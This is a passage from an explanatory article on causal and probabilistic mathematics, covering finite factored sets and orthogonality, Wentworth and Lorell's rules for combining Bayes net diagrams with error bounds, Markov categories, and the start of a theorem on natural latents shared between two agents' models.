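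Given Y = 1, the row factor alone fixes X but fails condition 2. Two rows and two columns are still possible, so the condition would require all four combinations to remain, but only two do. The histories of X and Z given Y = 1 therefore each consist of both factors. Given Z = 0, one whole column remains, and the history of X is the row factor alone.

X and Y are orthogonal given W when, for each value of W, their histories given that value have no factor in common. The weather and the error are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given the report; d-separation gives the same result for a collider. The definition also fixes the problem in the alarm example. Given A and B, no factor is needed to determine T, so T has an empty history and is orthogonal to the alarm.

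Many readers find conditional history hard to apply. On the AXRP podcast, Garrabrant described an easier method, which is to merge factors only as far as necessary to make the event a full grid again, and then compare ordinary histories on the new grid. In the original example with two sensors, the three factors are the weather, A's error and B's error. If A reports rain, the remaining worlds have either rain and no error in A, or sun and an error in A. Merging the weather and A's error gives one factor with two remaining values, which combine freely with B's error. So the weather is still orthogonal to B's error but no longer to A's.

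G, the agreement of the sensors, needs no merging. It depends only on whether the two errors match, so its history consists of the two error factors. The history of S is the weather factor, so G and S are orthogonal, as they should be.

### Why orthogonality matches independence

By Garrabrant's fundamental theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given W exactly when they are independent given W in every distribution that is a product over the factors. The theorem extends the soundness and completeness of d-separation to every variable definable on the worlds.

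Garrabrant's original proof turns events into polynomials. Give each value of each factor an unknown: s and r for sun and rain, g and b for a good report and a bad one. The polynomial of a world is the product of its unknowns, and the polynomial Q of an event is the sum over its worlds. Replacing the unknowns with probabilities turns Q into the probability of the event. Independence given W then means that, for all values x, y and w,

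Q(w) Q(x, y, w) = Q(x, w) Q(y, w).

If the histories of X and Y given w share no factors, each polynomial splits into a part that uses the history of X and a part that uses the other factors. Both sides of the equation are then the same product in a different order, so X and Y are independent given w whatever the probabilities are.

The converse takes more work.

1. Suppose independence holds in every product distribution. The difference between the two sides is then zero for all positive values of the unknowns, so it must be the zero polynomial. It follows that Q(w) divides Q(x, w) Q(y, w).
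2. Suppose also that some factor is in both histories. Split Q(w) into irreducible polynomials, which cannot be split further. Exactly one of them contains the unknowns of that factor.
3. An irreducible polynomial behaves like a prime number: if it divides a product, it divides one of the terms. This one must therefore divide Q(x, w) for every x, or Q(y, w) for every y.
4. If it divides Q(x, w) for every x, then within the event, X doesn't depend on any of the factors in that polynomial. The shared factor was therefore not in the history of X after all. The same reasoning applies to Y, so the histories cannot overlap.

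On the grid, a report of rain has the polynomial sb + rg, which doesn't factor, so the weather and the error are dependent given that report. They are independent given a correct report, because its polynomial sg + rg factors into (s + r)g.

### Which of two variables came first

The diagrams X → Y and Y → X are equivalent, so a researcher who knows the four probabilities but not how they arose can't use either diagram to tell whether the weather or the report comes first. Finite factored sets make this possible because they also take into account Z, which is whether X differs from Y.

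Rain and an error occur together with probability 0.03, which is 0.3 × 0.1, so X is independent of Z. A report of rain has probability 0.34. If it were independent of an error, the two would occur together with probability 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034, but they do so with probability 0.07, so Y is not independent of Z.

Now assume that X and Z are independent because of the structure of the process, which makes them orthogonal. The order follows in three steps.

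1. Y and Z together fix X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of Z. None is in the history of Z, so they are all in the history of Y.
2. X and Y together fix Z, so in the same way the whole history of Z is in the history of Y.
3. Z is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in the history of X.

X is therefore strictly before Y. The argument doesn't depend on a particular grid, so it holds for every factored set that could have produced the data, including those with unobserved factors.

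The conditional probabilities show the asymmetry behind this. Given the weather, the sensor has a single error rate of 10%, in rain or sun. Given the report, there are two error rates, because a report of rain is wrong 20.6% of the time and a report of sun 4.5% of the time. Both diagrams allow for two different error rates, so neither shows that one is enough when starting from the weather.

A researcher who thought of adding Z as a third node could also have found the order from a diagram. X and Z are independent until Y is known, so the only diagram faithful to the three variables is X → Y ← Z. In this small case, the gain comes from thinking to include Z. But the four worlds have fifteen partitions, and nothing distinguishes Z from the others in advance. A diagram with a node for every partition would again conflict with the intersection rule.

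The same calculation can identify which concepts are basic. In Garrabrant's example from the AXRP interview, an object shows a number, 0 or 1, in blue or green, and the number and colour are independent. Someone might instead describe the object by its number and whether it is "grue", which here means a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and grue are generally dependent, but their xor is colour, which is independent of number, so number and colour come before grue. Garrabrant suggests that individual neurons in a trained network may be like grue, mixtures of more basic quantities, though he presents this as a hope and doesn't expect to apply the mathematics directly.

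Garrabrant has also worked through a case with a third observed variable, C, an alarm that responds only to the report and is not perfectly reliable. The weather and the error are each independent of C given the report, and each dependent on C otherwise. In every factored set that fits these facts, the weather is strictly before the report and the report is strictly before the alarm. The proof is far longer than the two-variable proof.

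### Independencies that are accidents

The inference fails for the original sensors, where it rains half the time. The error is independent of both the weather and the report, since reports of rain and reports of sun are each wrong 10% of the time. Applying the argument to both independencies would put X strictly before Y and Y strictly before X. At least one of the independencies must be a coincidence of the particular probabilities, and we can't determine which from the data.

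The polynomials show how special this case is. For a report of rain and an error, the two sides of the independence equation differ by

Q(Y = 1) Q(Z = 1) − Q(Y = 1, Z = 1) Q(all worlds) = (s + r) g b (r − s).

If the sensor is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, this is zero only when r = s, so any chance of rain other than 1/2 makes the error depend on the report. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if an independence holds for every product distribution within some small distance of a given one, it holds for all product distributions. An accidental independence therefore disappears under some arbitrarily small change in the probabilities of the factors.

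The inference assumes that no such accident has occurred, which is the counterpart of assuming faithfulness for diagrams. Garrabrant himself raised the main difficulty with this assumption, which is that a reasoner's own probabilities often take exactly the values that cause accidents. For example, someone with no reason to favour either of two outcomes gives each a probability of 1/2. He told AXRP that neither his framework nor Pearl's can handle this. He proposed adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two factors are interchangeable, but he had not worked out how to do inference with them and did not expect the fundamental theorem to carry over unchanged.

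### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues restate the theory in ordinary random-variable terms. A factored space model consists of a grid of worlds and a function that gives what an observer sees in each world. Several worlds may look the same to the observer, so the model can include hidden structure. They call orthogonality "structural independence" and the ordering "structural time". They also show that structural independence alone determines the ordering: X is before Y exactly when every variable structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X.

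A user can convert any diagram into a factored space model. The model has one factor for each node and each combination of values its parents can take, and that factor gives the value the node would take with those parent values. If X is the weather, either rain or sun, and Y is a sensor's report, the diagram X → Y becomes three factors: the weather, what the sensor would report in rain, and what it would report in sun. D-separation between nodes then matches structural independence, and one node is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second. So a user can still use d-separation for the nodes and work out histories only for variables computed from them.

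This three-factor model can also produce the probabilities in the table. But the history of Z then contains all three factors, so X and Z would be independent only if the two error rates happened to be exactly equal. The inference from two variables amounts to ruling out that coincidence.

Structural independence obeys the semi-graphoid axioms, as probability and d-separation do. Two further rules separate the three.

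| Rule | Independence in a distribution | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, the fifth graphoid rule | can fail | holds | can fail |
| Composition: X ⊥ Y \| W and X ⊥ Z \| W give X ⊥ {Y, Z} \| W | can fail | holds | holds |

Intersection must fail in any theory that allows variables to be functions of one another. Even without intersection, structural independence differs from independence in one distribution, because only structural independence always satisfies composition. In the contest where two matching coins win a prize, the prize is independent of each coin but not of the pair. Structurally, the prize depends on each coin, because each coin is one of its sources. This dependence doesn't appear in the distribution because the coins are exactly fair.

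### Infinitely many factors

Histories can fail to exist when there are infinitely many factors. In an endless sequence of coin tosses, for example, the tosses after the first ten determine whether heads comes up only finitely many times, and so do the tosses after the first million. No toss belongs to every set that determines the answer, so there is no smallest such set.

The fundamental theorem also fails in another of Garrabrant's examples from the AXRP interview. The two variables are whether every toss in an infinite sequence is heads and whether every toss is tails. In any product distribution, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the variables are always independent, even though each depends on every toss.

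Mayer solves both problems by choosing a reference distribution and considering only the product distributions that assign probability zero to the same events. Mayer also makes the history random, so the set of factors can vary from one outcome to another. This is necessary because each value of a continuous variable usually has probability zero, so histories can't be defined one value at a time. Mayer proves that X and Y are independent given W in all these distributions exactly when their histories given W are disjoint with probability 1.

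In this version, a question has an empty history if its answer is certain under the reference distribution. One such question is whether there are finitely many heads, since for independent tosses the probability of this is always 0 or 1. The same is true of at least one of the questions of whether every toss is heads and whether every toss is tails. This theory is harder to apply than the finite one. Mayer gives a counterexample showing that it is no longer enough to check whether the remaining worlds form a full grid.

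### How much data and search the method needs

The theorem is about exact independence, but data can only show that two variables are close to independent. In the example with 30% rain, the dependence between the report and the error is 0.04 bits. A chi-squared test at the 5% level needs about 120 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it rained 49% of the time, the same test would need about 55,000.

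The independence of the weather and the error is just as delicate. If the sensor erred 11% of the time in rain and 10% in sun, X and Z would be dependent and the argument's premise would be false, but detecting the dependence would take about 35,000 observations. Garrabrant replies that Pearl's methods for inferring causes from data have the same limitation. He told AXRP that inferring time makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times".

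The comparison with Pearl is partly fair, but a researcher who uses factored sets has many more variables to test, because each partition counts as a variable. Two binary observations give 15 partitions, three give 4,140, and four give more than 10 billion. With so many variables, some weak dependencies will look like independence in any finite sample.

Searching through the possible models is no easier. A set of four worlds has 4 factorisations, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of sixteen has about 182 billion. These counts leave out models with hidden structure, which can have any number of extra worlds. Converting the five-node alarm diagram, for example, gives 11 factors and 2,048 worlds, although an observer can distinguish only 32.

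The argument about X and Y avoided this search by reasoning about histories in general. Garrabrant thinks a program could look for proofs of that kind, which derive an order from a list of observed independencies. When he spoke to AXRP, he had worked out only a couple of examples by hand, and it was still unknown whether an algorithm could always determine the order.

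## Deriving a new diagram from several others

Researchers often know several partial facts about one system, each easiest to draw as its own diagram. For example, one team may understand how two sensors are related, while another knows what goes into the logbook. Wentworth and Lorell give rules for combining such diagrams in their online post *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, and their 2025 paper repeats several of the proofs. Each rule takes diagrams that one distribution satisfies, exactly or to within some error, and gives a new diagram that the same distribution satisfies, with a limit on the new error.

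The main benefit of the rules is that they save work. Before the post appeared, someone who later commented on it spent two or three days using the graphoid axioms to prove the theorem the rules were made for, and got weaker error bounds.

### Dividing an error among the variables

Most of the proofs use the chain rule for KL divergence. Take any two distributions P and R over X₁, …, Xₙ, and write each as a product of conditional probabilities. The logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum, so

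D(P ‖ R) = Σᵢ E[ log₂ ( P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / R(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ) ],

where E is the average over outcomes drawn from P. Each term is an average of KL divergences between two distributions for Xᵢ, so no term is negative.

Let R be the product that a diagram specifies. If the variables are ordered so that no arrow runs from a later variable to an earlier one, then R(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) equals P(xᵢ | paᵢ). The error of the diagram is then the sum e₁ + … + eₙ, where eᵢ is the mutual information between Xᵢ and the earlier variables that are not its parents, given its parents.

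In the bidding diagram S → A → B, the term for S is zero because no variable comes before it, and the term for A is zero because A has an arrow from S. The whole error of 0.21 bits comes from B, which has no arrow from S.

### Moving the root of a chain

The simplest rule applies to a chain in which all the arrows point away from one node, the root. Making any other node the root leaves the error unchanged. For the two sensors, S → A → B, S ← A → B and S ← A ← B therefore all have an error of 0.21 bits.

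The proof moves the root one step at a time. Each step uses P(xₖ) P(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ) = P(xₖ₊₁) P(xₖ | xₖ₊₁), the same identity that makes A → S → B and A ← S → B equivalent. The same steps work for a tree, where each node except the root has one parent.

Re-rooting is useful in the middle of a proof, when two diagrams have arrows that point in conflicting directions and one has to be redrawn. It is rarely informative by itself.

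### The Frankenstein rule

The Frankenstein rule builds a new diagram out of parts of others. It has two preconditions:

- All the diagrams are over the same variables.
- A single order of the variables respects every diagram.

The diagrams have a shared order exactly when combining all their arrows in one picture creates no loop. In that case, a new diagram can take each variable's parents from any one of the original diagrams, and the distribution satisfies it. If the original diagrams have errors ε₁, …, εₘ, the new diagram's error is at most ε₁ + … + εₘ.

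For example, suppose a clerk writes sensor A's report in a logbook, and C is the entry. The sensors' engineers know that A and B err independently, but they know nothing about the logbook, so they draw arrows into C from S, A and B. An auditor knows that the clerk looks only at A, but not how the sensors are related, so the auditor draws an arrow from A to B. Both diagrams are consistent with the order S, A, B, C. Taking B's parents from the engineers and C's from the auditor gives a diagram with only the arrows S → A, S → B and A → C, fewer than in either original.

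Now suppose neither team is quite right. In 20% of the cases where the sensors disagree, a technician resets B to match A. The clerk copies B instead of A in 5% of entries.

| Variable | Parents (engineers) | Error term | Parents (auditor) | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| A | S | 0 | S | 0 |
| B | S | 0.0215 | S, A | 0 |
| C | S, A, B | 0 | A | 0.0204 |

The rule limits the error of the combined diagram to 0.0215 + 0.0204 = 0.0419 bits. The error here equals that limit because the combination uses both nonzero terms. Taking B's parents from the auditor and C's from the engineers instead would give a diagram with every possible arrow and no error, although the simple bound would still be 0.0419 bits.

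The reason for the difference is in the proof. Let e(i, j) be the error term for variable i in diagram j, and let s(i) be the diagram from which variable i takes its parents.

1. By the chain rule, the error of the combined diagram is Σᵢ e(i, s(i)).
2. This is at most Σᵢ Σⱼ e(i, j), since the additional terms are not negative.
3. Adding up the terms of each diagram separately turns this into Σⱼ Σᵢ e(i, j).
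4. By the chain rule again, Σᵢ e(i, j) is the error of diagram j, so the total is at most Σⱼ εⱼ.

If all the original errors are zero, the new diagram's error is zero too. If the individual terms are known, we can stop at line 1 and add up only the terms the combined diagram uses. This gives a much tighter bound when there are many diagrams, because the simple bound adds all their errors even though each variable uses only one diagram.

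The shared order matters because each term compares P(xᵢ | paᵢ) with the probability of xᵢ given all the earlier variables, so "earlier" has to mean the same thing in every diagram. Without a shared order, the rule can fail. For example, every distribution over the two sensors satisfies both A → B and B → A. If A took its parents from A → B and B took its parents from B → A, neither would have any, and the resulting diagram without arrows would have an error of 0.32 bits.

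Each variable must take its whole set of parents from one diagram, so it is also a mistake to keep only the arrows that the diagrams share. Suppose Y and W are exact copies of a fair coin X, the case in which the intersection rule fails. The diagrams Y → W → X and W ← Y → X are both exact, and the order Y, W, X is consistent with both, but they share no arrow into X. Keeping only the shared arrows would leave X with no parents, which gives an error of one bit.

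To combine diagrams over different variables, we first redraw them over the same variables. We can add a missing variable to a diagram as a child of all the others without increasing the error, because the new variable's factor then conditions on all of them. We can also split a node that stands for several variables into separate nodes with an arrow between every pair, as long as each new node keeps all the arrows of the old one.

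A reader of the post asked how this differs from algorithms such as PC (Peter–Clark), which infer causal structure from data. Those algorithms produce a diagram from the results of independence tests, whereas these rules start from diagrams already established. The rules don't assume faithfulness or guarantee that the result has as few arrows as possible. The reply suggested using them when two groups of scientists have found different diagrams for the same system and want a single one with few arrows.

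### Joint independence

If each variable is independent of all the others taken together, then they are jointly independent, so their distribution satisfies the diagram with no arrows. In the approximate version, each variable Xᵢ shares at most εᵢ bits with the rest, and the diagram with no arrows has an error of at most ε₁ + … + εₙ. The rule also holds conditional on another variable Y.

The Frankenstein rule lets us derive a diagram with no arrows from several others that share an order of the variables. For each Xᵢ, we draw a diagram in which Xᵢ has no arrows and every pair of the other variables has one, pointing from earlier to later. The error of this diagram is the mutual information between Xᵢ and the other variables. We then combine the diagrams by taking each variable's parents from the diagram in which it has none.

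For example, let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits and let X₃ = X₁ xor X₂ xor N, where N is a noise bit that is 1 with probability 0.45. Someone who knows X₁ and X₂ can guess X₃ correctly 55% of the time, so 0.9928 of its 1 bit of entropy remains. X₃ therefore shares 0.0072 bits with X₁ and X₂ together. By symmetry, X₁ and X₂ each share the same amount with the other two bits, so the bound is 3 × 0.0072 = 0.022 bits.

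The true error is only 0.0072 bits. In the order X₁, X₂, X₃, the term for X₁ is zero because nothing comes before it, and the term for X₂ is zero because X₁ and X₂ are independent. The bound counts the same three-way dependence once for each variable.

One can always make a small improvement by leaving out the largest εᵢ, because the first variable in the order has an error term of zero and any variable can go first.

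| Three bits | Each with one other | Each with the other two | Simple bound | Largest term left out | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xor with noise 0.45 | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.0072 |
| Xor without noise | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three copies of a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The copies show that the improved bound can't be made smaller in general. The xor rows show why the rule requires each variable to be independent of all the others together. Every pair of bits in those rows is exactly independent, so a rule based on pairs would wrongly give an error of zero.

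### Factorisation transfer

The remaining general rules involve comparing two distributions. If Q satisfies a diagram exactly, and the true distribution P is close enough to Q that D(P ‖ Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the same diagram with an error of at most ε. For example, Q might model repeated rolls of a die as fair and independent, when the real die is slightly biased and its rolls are slightly correlated. D(P ‖ Q) then bounds how far the real rolls are from being independent.

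The proof again goes through the variables in an order that respects the diagram.

1. By the chain rule, D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ E[ log₂ ( P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / Q(xᵢ | paᵢ) ) ], because Q satisfies the diagram.
2. Multiply and divide by P(xᵢ | paᵢ) inside each logarithm. The sum splits into Σᵢ E[ log₂ ( P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / P(xᵢ | paᵢ) ) ] and Σᵢ E[ log₂ ( P(xᵢ | paᵢ) / Q(xᵢ | paᵢ) ) ].
3. The sum with P(xᵢ | paᵢ) in the denominator is the error of the diagram for P.
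4. The sum with Q in the denominator is made up of averages of KL divergences, so it is not negative. Dropping it leaves D(P ‖ Q) ≥ the error of the diagram.

In one model Q of the two sensors, the reports are independent and each sensor reports rain 70% of the time. The divergence D(P ‖ Q) is 0.57 bits, so the rule limits the error of the diagram without arrows to 0.57 bits. The true error is 0.32 bits, and the other 0.25 bits come from Q's wrong rate of rain reports.

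The proof also shows why the error of a diagram uses P's own conditional probabilities. Of all the distributions that satisfy the diagram, the one with those conditional probabilities is closest to P.

The true distribution P must come before the model Q in the divergence, as in D(P ‖ Q). Suppose A is 0 half the time and otherwise takes one of 1,024 other values with equal probability, and B is a copy of A. Let Q be the model in which both are always 0, which satisfies the diagram without arrows. Then D(Q ‖ P) is only 1 bit, even though A and B share 6 bits of information. D(P ‖ Q) is infinite, because Q gives zero probability to outcomes that occur.

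### One rule for everything a single diagram implies

Wentworth and Lorell's post originally listed several minor "bookkeeping rules", such as adding an arrow or merging two nodes. Wentworth later replaced them with one statement: if every distribution that satisfies diagram G also satisfies diagram H, then for any distribution, H's error is no larger than G's.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let Q be the product that G specifies, with conditional probabilities taken from P. The error of G is then D(P ‖ Q).
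2. Q satisfies G, so by assumption it also satisfies H.
3. By factorisation transfer, the error of H for P is at most D(P ‖ Q).

An exact implication from one diagram to another therefore never needs a separate error analysis. Adding an arrow is the obvious example. The new diagram may not be Markov equivalent to the original, a concern one commenter raised, but the rule only requires the original to imply the new one. When each diagram implies the other, as in re-rooting, their errors must be equal.

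The rule also covers d-separation. If Z d-separates X from Y in a diagram with error ε, then X and Y share at most ε bits given Z. For example, if a distribution is within 0.05 bits of the alarm diagram, the two sensors share at most 0.05 bits given the weather, and the weather and the neighbour's washing share at most 0.05 bits given the alarm.

*From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* uses the same relation to arrange all the diagrams over a set of variables. It links G to H when the error of H is no larger than that of G for every distribution. By the bookkeeping rule, these are exactly the pairs in which G implies H.

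### A plausible rule that fails

One of the original bookkeeping rules was false. It let people reorder the nodes of a complete subgraph (a group of nodes in which every pair is joined by an arrow) in any way that created no loop.

Two linked nodes form a complete subgraph, so the rule would allow reversing the arrow between B and C in A → B → C, which gives A → B ← C. If A, B and C are copies of one fair coin flip, they satisfy A → B → C with zero error. But A → B ← C implies that A and C are independent, so its error is 1 bit.

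The algebra behind re-rooting makes the rule look safe. It is true that P(b) P(c | b) = P(c) P(b | c). But B has a parent outside the group, so the product for the chain contains P(b | a) P(c | b), and the exchange has to be made with A known throughout:

P(b | a) P(c | b, a) = P(c | a) P(b | c, a).

Reversing the arrow from B to C therefore requires first adding an arrow from A to C. Adding it is legitimate, but it produces a triangle, which no longer shows that A and C are independent given B. In general, reversing an arrow loses no independence from the diagram when the two nodes have the same other parents.

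The mistake came to light when a commenter on the post used the rule to prove the main theorem without one of its assumptions. A counterexample built from bit strings then showed that this stronger theorem was false, and the faulty step was a reordering. Wentworth and Lorell's correction keeps the rule for groups with no incoming arrows, which is enough for their proof, and leaves the most general version open. The same commenter suggested that a reordering does not increase the error when it neither creates nor removes a collider with unlinked parents. This is correct and follows from Verma and Pearl's test for equivalent diagrams together with the bookkeeping rule.

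### Stitching two models together

Sometimes two diagrams share only some of their variables. For example, an engineer may have a diagram of a control system and a scientist a diagram of its environment, with both including the sensors and actuators that connect the system to the environment. The stitching rule joins such diagrams at their shared variables.

An engineer and a soil scientist each draw a diagram of a garden with automatic watering. M is the soil moisture, R the sensor's reading, K the controller's internal state, V whether the valve opens, and N the soil moisture afterwards. The engineer draws R → K → V. The soil scientist, who knows nothing about the controller, draws M → R, R → V, V → N and M → N. Both diagrams include R and V.

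The rule has three preconditions.

- The shared variables form a Markov blanket, meaning that the unshared variables on one side are independent of those on the other once the shared ones are known. Here K must be independent of M and N given R and V.
- No shared variable has unshared parents in both diagrams. R has the parent M in the soil diagram, but none in the engineer's. V has the parent K in the engineer's diagram, and its only parent in the soil diagram is R, which is shared.
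- A single order respects both diagrams, such as M, R, K, V, N.

Each unshared variable keeps its parents. A shared variable takes its parents from the diagram in which it has an unshared parent. If it has no unshared parent in either diagram, it can take its parents from either one. In the garden example, the result is M → R → K → V → N with an extra arrow M → N. The scientist's arrow from the reading to the valve is gone because the controller now accounts for it.

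The stitched diagram's error is at most the sum of the two original diagrams' errors and the blanket condition's error. If the engineer's diagram has an error of 0.02 bits, the scientist's has an error of 0.03 bits, and K shares 0.01 bits with the soil given R and V, then the stitched diagram's error is at most 0.06 bits.

The proof of the bound starts with the product of the two factorised distributions, divided by the probability of the shared variables, which would otherwise be counted twice. The three errors add up to the divergence of the true distribution from this expression. Each shared variable has a factor in both diagrams, and the stitched diagram uses only one. By the second precondition, the unused factors depend only on shared variables, so their product is a distribution over the shared variables alone. The sum of the three errors therefore equals the error of the stitched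 diagram plus the divergence of the true distribution of the shared variables from this product. That divergence can't be negative, so the error of the stitched diagram is at most the sum of the three errors.

The leftover factors in the garden are P(r) from the engineer and P(v | r) from the scientist. Their product is P(r, v), so nothing is dropped and the stitched diagram has the full error of 0.06 bits.

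The blanket condition needs checking even when the two sides look unrelated. For example, let X and Y be independent fair bits and Z = X xor Y, with Y as the shared variable. Neither the diagram over X and Y nor the one over Y and Z needs an arrow, so stitching them together without the blanket condition would give a diagram with no arrows, which is wrong by 1 bit. Measuring the error of the blanket condition would reveal this.

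Stitching may not be an independent rule. A commenter derived the stitch in Wentworth and Lorell's main proof from the Frankenstein rule, after adding the missing variables to each diagram. They sketched how to do the same for any stitch, but did not work out the case where variables from the two sides alternate in the shared order.

### Attaching a copy of a variable

Wentworth and Lorell add a rule for variables that are functions of others. They write Y ← X → Y to mean that Y is independent of a copy of itself given X, which is possible only if X determines Y. The error of this diagram is H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

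Suppose Y ← X → Y holds to within ε, and another diagram containing X holds to within ε′. Then attaching a copy of Y to that diagram as a child of X gives a new diagram that holds to within ε + ε′. Wentworth and Lorell call this the dangly bit lemma.

The proof uses the chain rule once. If Z stands for the other variables in the diagram, attaching the copy adds an error term of I(Y; Z | X), since X is the copy's only parent. This term is at most H(Y | X), because the information Y shares with Z given X can't exceed the entropy of Y given X.

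The error sometimes equals the bound. Suppose each sensor errs 1% of the time, so H(A | S) is 0.08 bits. The diagram A ← S → B has no error, but attaching a second copy of A to S gives an error of 0.08 bits, because the two copies always agree, even when they are wrong. Attaching A to the smaller diagram S → B, which doesn't already contain it, adds no error, although the bound is still 0.08 bits.

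### Whether the list of rules is complete

With a single starting diagram, d-separation is enough to determine which other diagrams follow. To test whether G implies H, we order the variables so that each comes after its parents in H. We then use d-separation in G to check that, given its parents in H, each variable is independent of the other variables before it. G implies H exactly when every check succeeds.

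With several starting diagrams, the bookkeeping and Frankenstein rules together derive exactly the same independencies as the semi-graphoid axioms. Symmetry, decomposition and weak union follow from the bookkeeping rules, and contraction is a Frankenstein step. In the order Z, X, Y, W, the premise X ⊥ Y | Z removes the arrow from X to Y, and the premise X ⊥ W | {Z, Y} removes the arrow from X to W. Combining the two diagrams removes both arrows, which gives X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z. Conversely, every independency in a combined diagram follows by the axioms from those in the original diagrams.

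These two rules therefore can't derive the rule that Studený found outside the axioms. Someone could add it to the list, even for approximate work, because the argument that proves it also gives an error bound:

I(X; Z | Y) ≤ I(X; Y | Z) + I(X; Z | W) + I(X; W | Y).

But since no finite list of rules generates every valid inference about independence, more would always be missing.

In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether such rules can be fully classified, and whether they follow from the axioms of some type of category. She suggested making the first question precise by asking how hard it is for a computer to decide whether one diagram follows from a set of others. If every such inference could be built from a set of basic moves, and there were a limit on how many moves a proof could need, proofs would probably be quick to check, even if they were hard to find.

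Li proved in 2024 that no algorithm can decide whether an independence follows from two diagrams. Nor can any algorithm decide whether a third diagram follows from them, because any single independence X ⊥ Y | Z can be drawn as a diagram. The variables are ordered with Z first, then X, Y and everything else, and every arrow from an earlier variable to a later one is drawn except the one from X to Y.

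It also rules out an infinite complete list, as long as a computer could check each step of a derivation. With such a list, one program could search for a derivation while another searched for a counterexample. One of them would always succeed, which would decide the question.

A complete list would also have to include error bounds. *Approximate Implication for PGMs* studies when an exact implication between independencies also holds approximately, meaning that the error of the conclusion is at most a fixed factor λ times the total error of the premises. All of Wentworth and Lorell's rules have λ = 1. An approximate implication always gives the exact one, but the reverse has to be proved for each class of rules. A later section describes a case in which [errors do not add up](#) this way.

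### String diagrams and Markov categories

Kosoy's question about categories is about a different kind of probability diagram. A category is a collection of objects with maps between them that can be composed. nLab's *Markov category* explains that the maps in a Markov category behave like random functions. Mathematicians calculate with these maps by drawing string diagrams, in which each wire is a variable and each box is a random process that turns inputs into outputs. Splitting a wire copies its value, and ending it discards the value.

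In the translation from an ordinary diagram, every node becomes a box that takes in its parents' wires, and its output wire splits into one branch for each child. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) note in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* that the main difference is the explicit copying.

Two laws illustrate the calculations. Running a box and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input, because probabilities add up to 1. Copying a box's output is the same as copying its input and running the box on each copy only when the box is deterministic. If the box tosses a coin, for example, running it twice can give different results, but copies of a single result always agree.

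Jacobs and colleagues add rules for conditioning, which let them answer questions about a network by redrawing it. One of their examples is a fault tree with an or-gate whose inputs are on with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3. They condition on the gate's output and redraw the tree until it becomes a single process from that output to the top event. The top event has probability 1/8 if the gate is on and can't happen if it is off.

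Kosoy asked whether the combination rules are theorems in every Markov category, and pointed out that fewer of them might hold in this more abstract setting. Lorxus, a commenter who had spent a summer on the problem, had derived joint independence from the general laws of string diagrams, but expected to have to assume the Frankenstein rule and doubted that stitching would follow from the laws either.

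That may be too pessimistic about the exact Frankenstein rule. *The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) uses a criterion called the ordered Markov property to establish when a distribution has the form of a given string diagram. The criterion requires one conditional independence for each box, and a function that assigns times to the parts of the diagram determines which one. If a distribution satisfies two diagrams with the same timing, it has the independencies required for the boxes of both. It should then also meet the criterion for any diagram that combines boxes from the two, by the same argument as for ordinary diagrams. The error bounds would need something more, since the equations of a Markov category express only exact equality.

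*A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (2024) proves a completeness theorem for string diagrams whose wires carry two-valued variables and whose boxes have specific probabilities. Whenever two such diagrams describe the same random process, the paper's equations can turn one into the other. This doesn't conflict with Li's theorem, because every probability is given, so one could calculate both processes and compare them. The combination rules, by contrast, have to work for every distribution that satisfies the starting diagrams, with no limit on how many values each variable can take.

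## Proving that one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's

Wentworth and Lorell built their combination rules to prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions using different models. Each agent has a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, and the two models agree on the probability of every combination of values. Each model also contains a latent variable, an unobserved variable that explains how the observables are related. Alice's latent and Bob's may have nothing obvious in common, and because the predictions match, no observation of X₁ and X₂ could show that one model is wrong and the other right. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous.

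The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. Bob can then work out the value of her latent from his own, and so express her concept in his terms.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a factory paints a pair of dice the same colour, red or blue with equal probability, and someone rolls them. X₁ is the colour and number of the first die, and X₂ is the colour and number of the second.

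A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given M, which is written as the diagram X₁ ← M → X₂. The error of this diagram is I(X₁; X₂ | M), the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once M is known. The colour is a mediator, and so is the colour together with the first number, although the number is unnecessary. The first number alone is not a mediator, because it doesn't explain why the dice match in colour. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents are both mediators.

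A latent R is deterministically redundant if each observable alone determines its value. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a "redund" and write the condition as two diagrams, R ← X₁ → R and R ← X₂ → R. As in the dangly bit lemma, the first diagram means that X₁ determines R, with an error of H(R | X₁), the average of −log₂ P(r | x₁). The two copies of R always agree, but under the diagram, the second is drawn independently given X₁, so it matches the first copy's value r only with probability P(r | x₁).

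The colour of the dice is a redund, because either die shows it. A latent that is both a mediator and a redund is a natural latent, so the colour is one. (A weaker, stochastic form of redundancy asks only that each observable make the other uninformative about the latent.)

### Why a mediator determines a redund

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is a redund over them, then M determines R. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an online post, compares M to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Anything at both ends must have come through the pipe, so it is also in M.

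The proof by diagrams uses the dangly bit lemma twice.

1. Start with X₁ ← M → X₂, which has an error of I(X₁; X₂ | M).
2. Attach a copy of R to X₁. This gives R ← X₁ ← M → X₂ and adds at most H(R | X₁).
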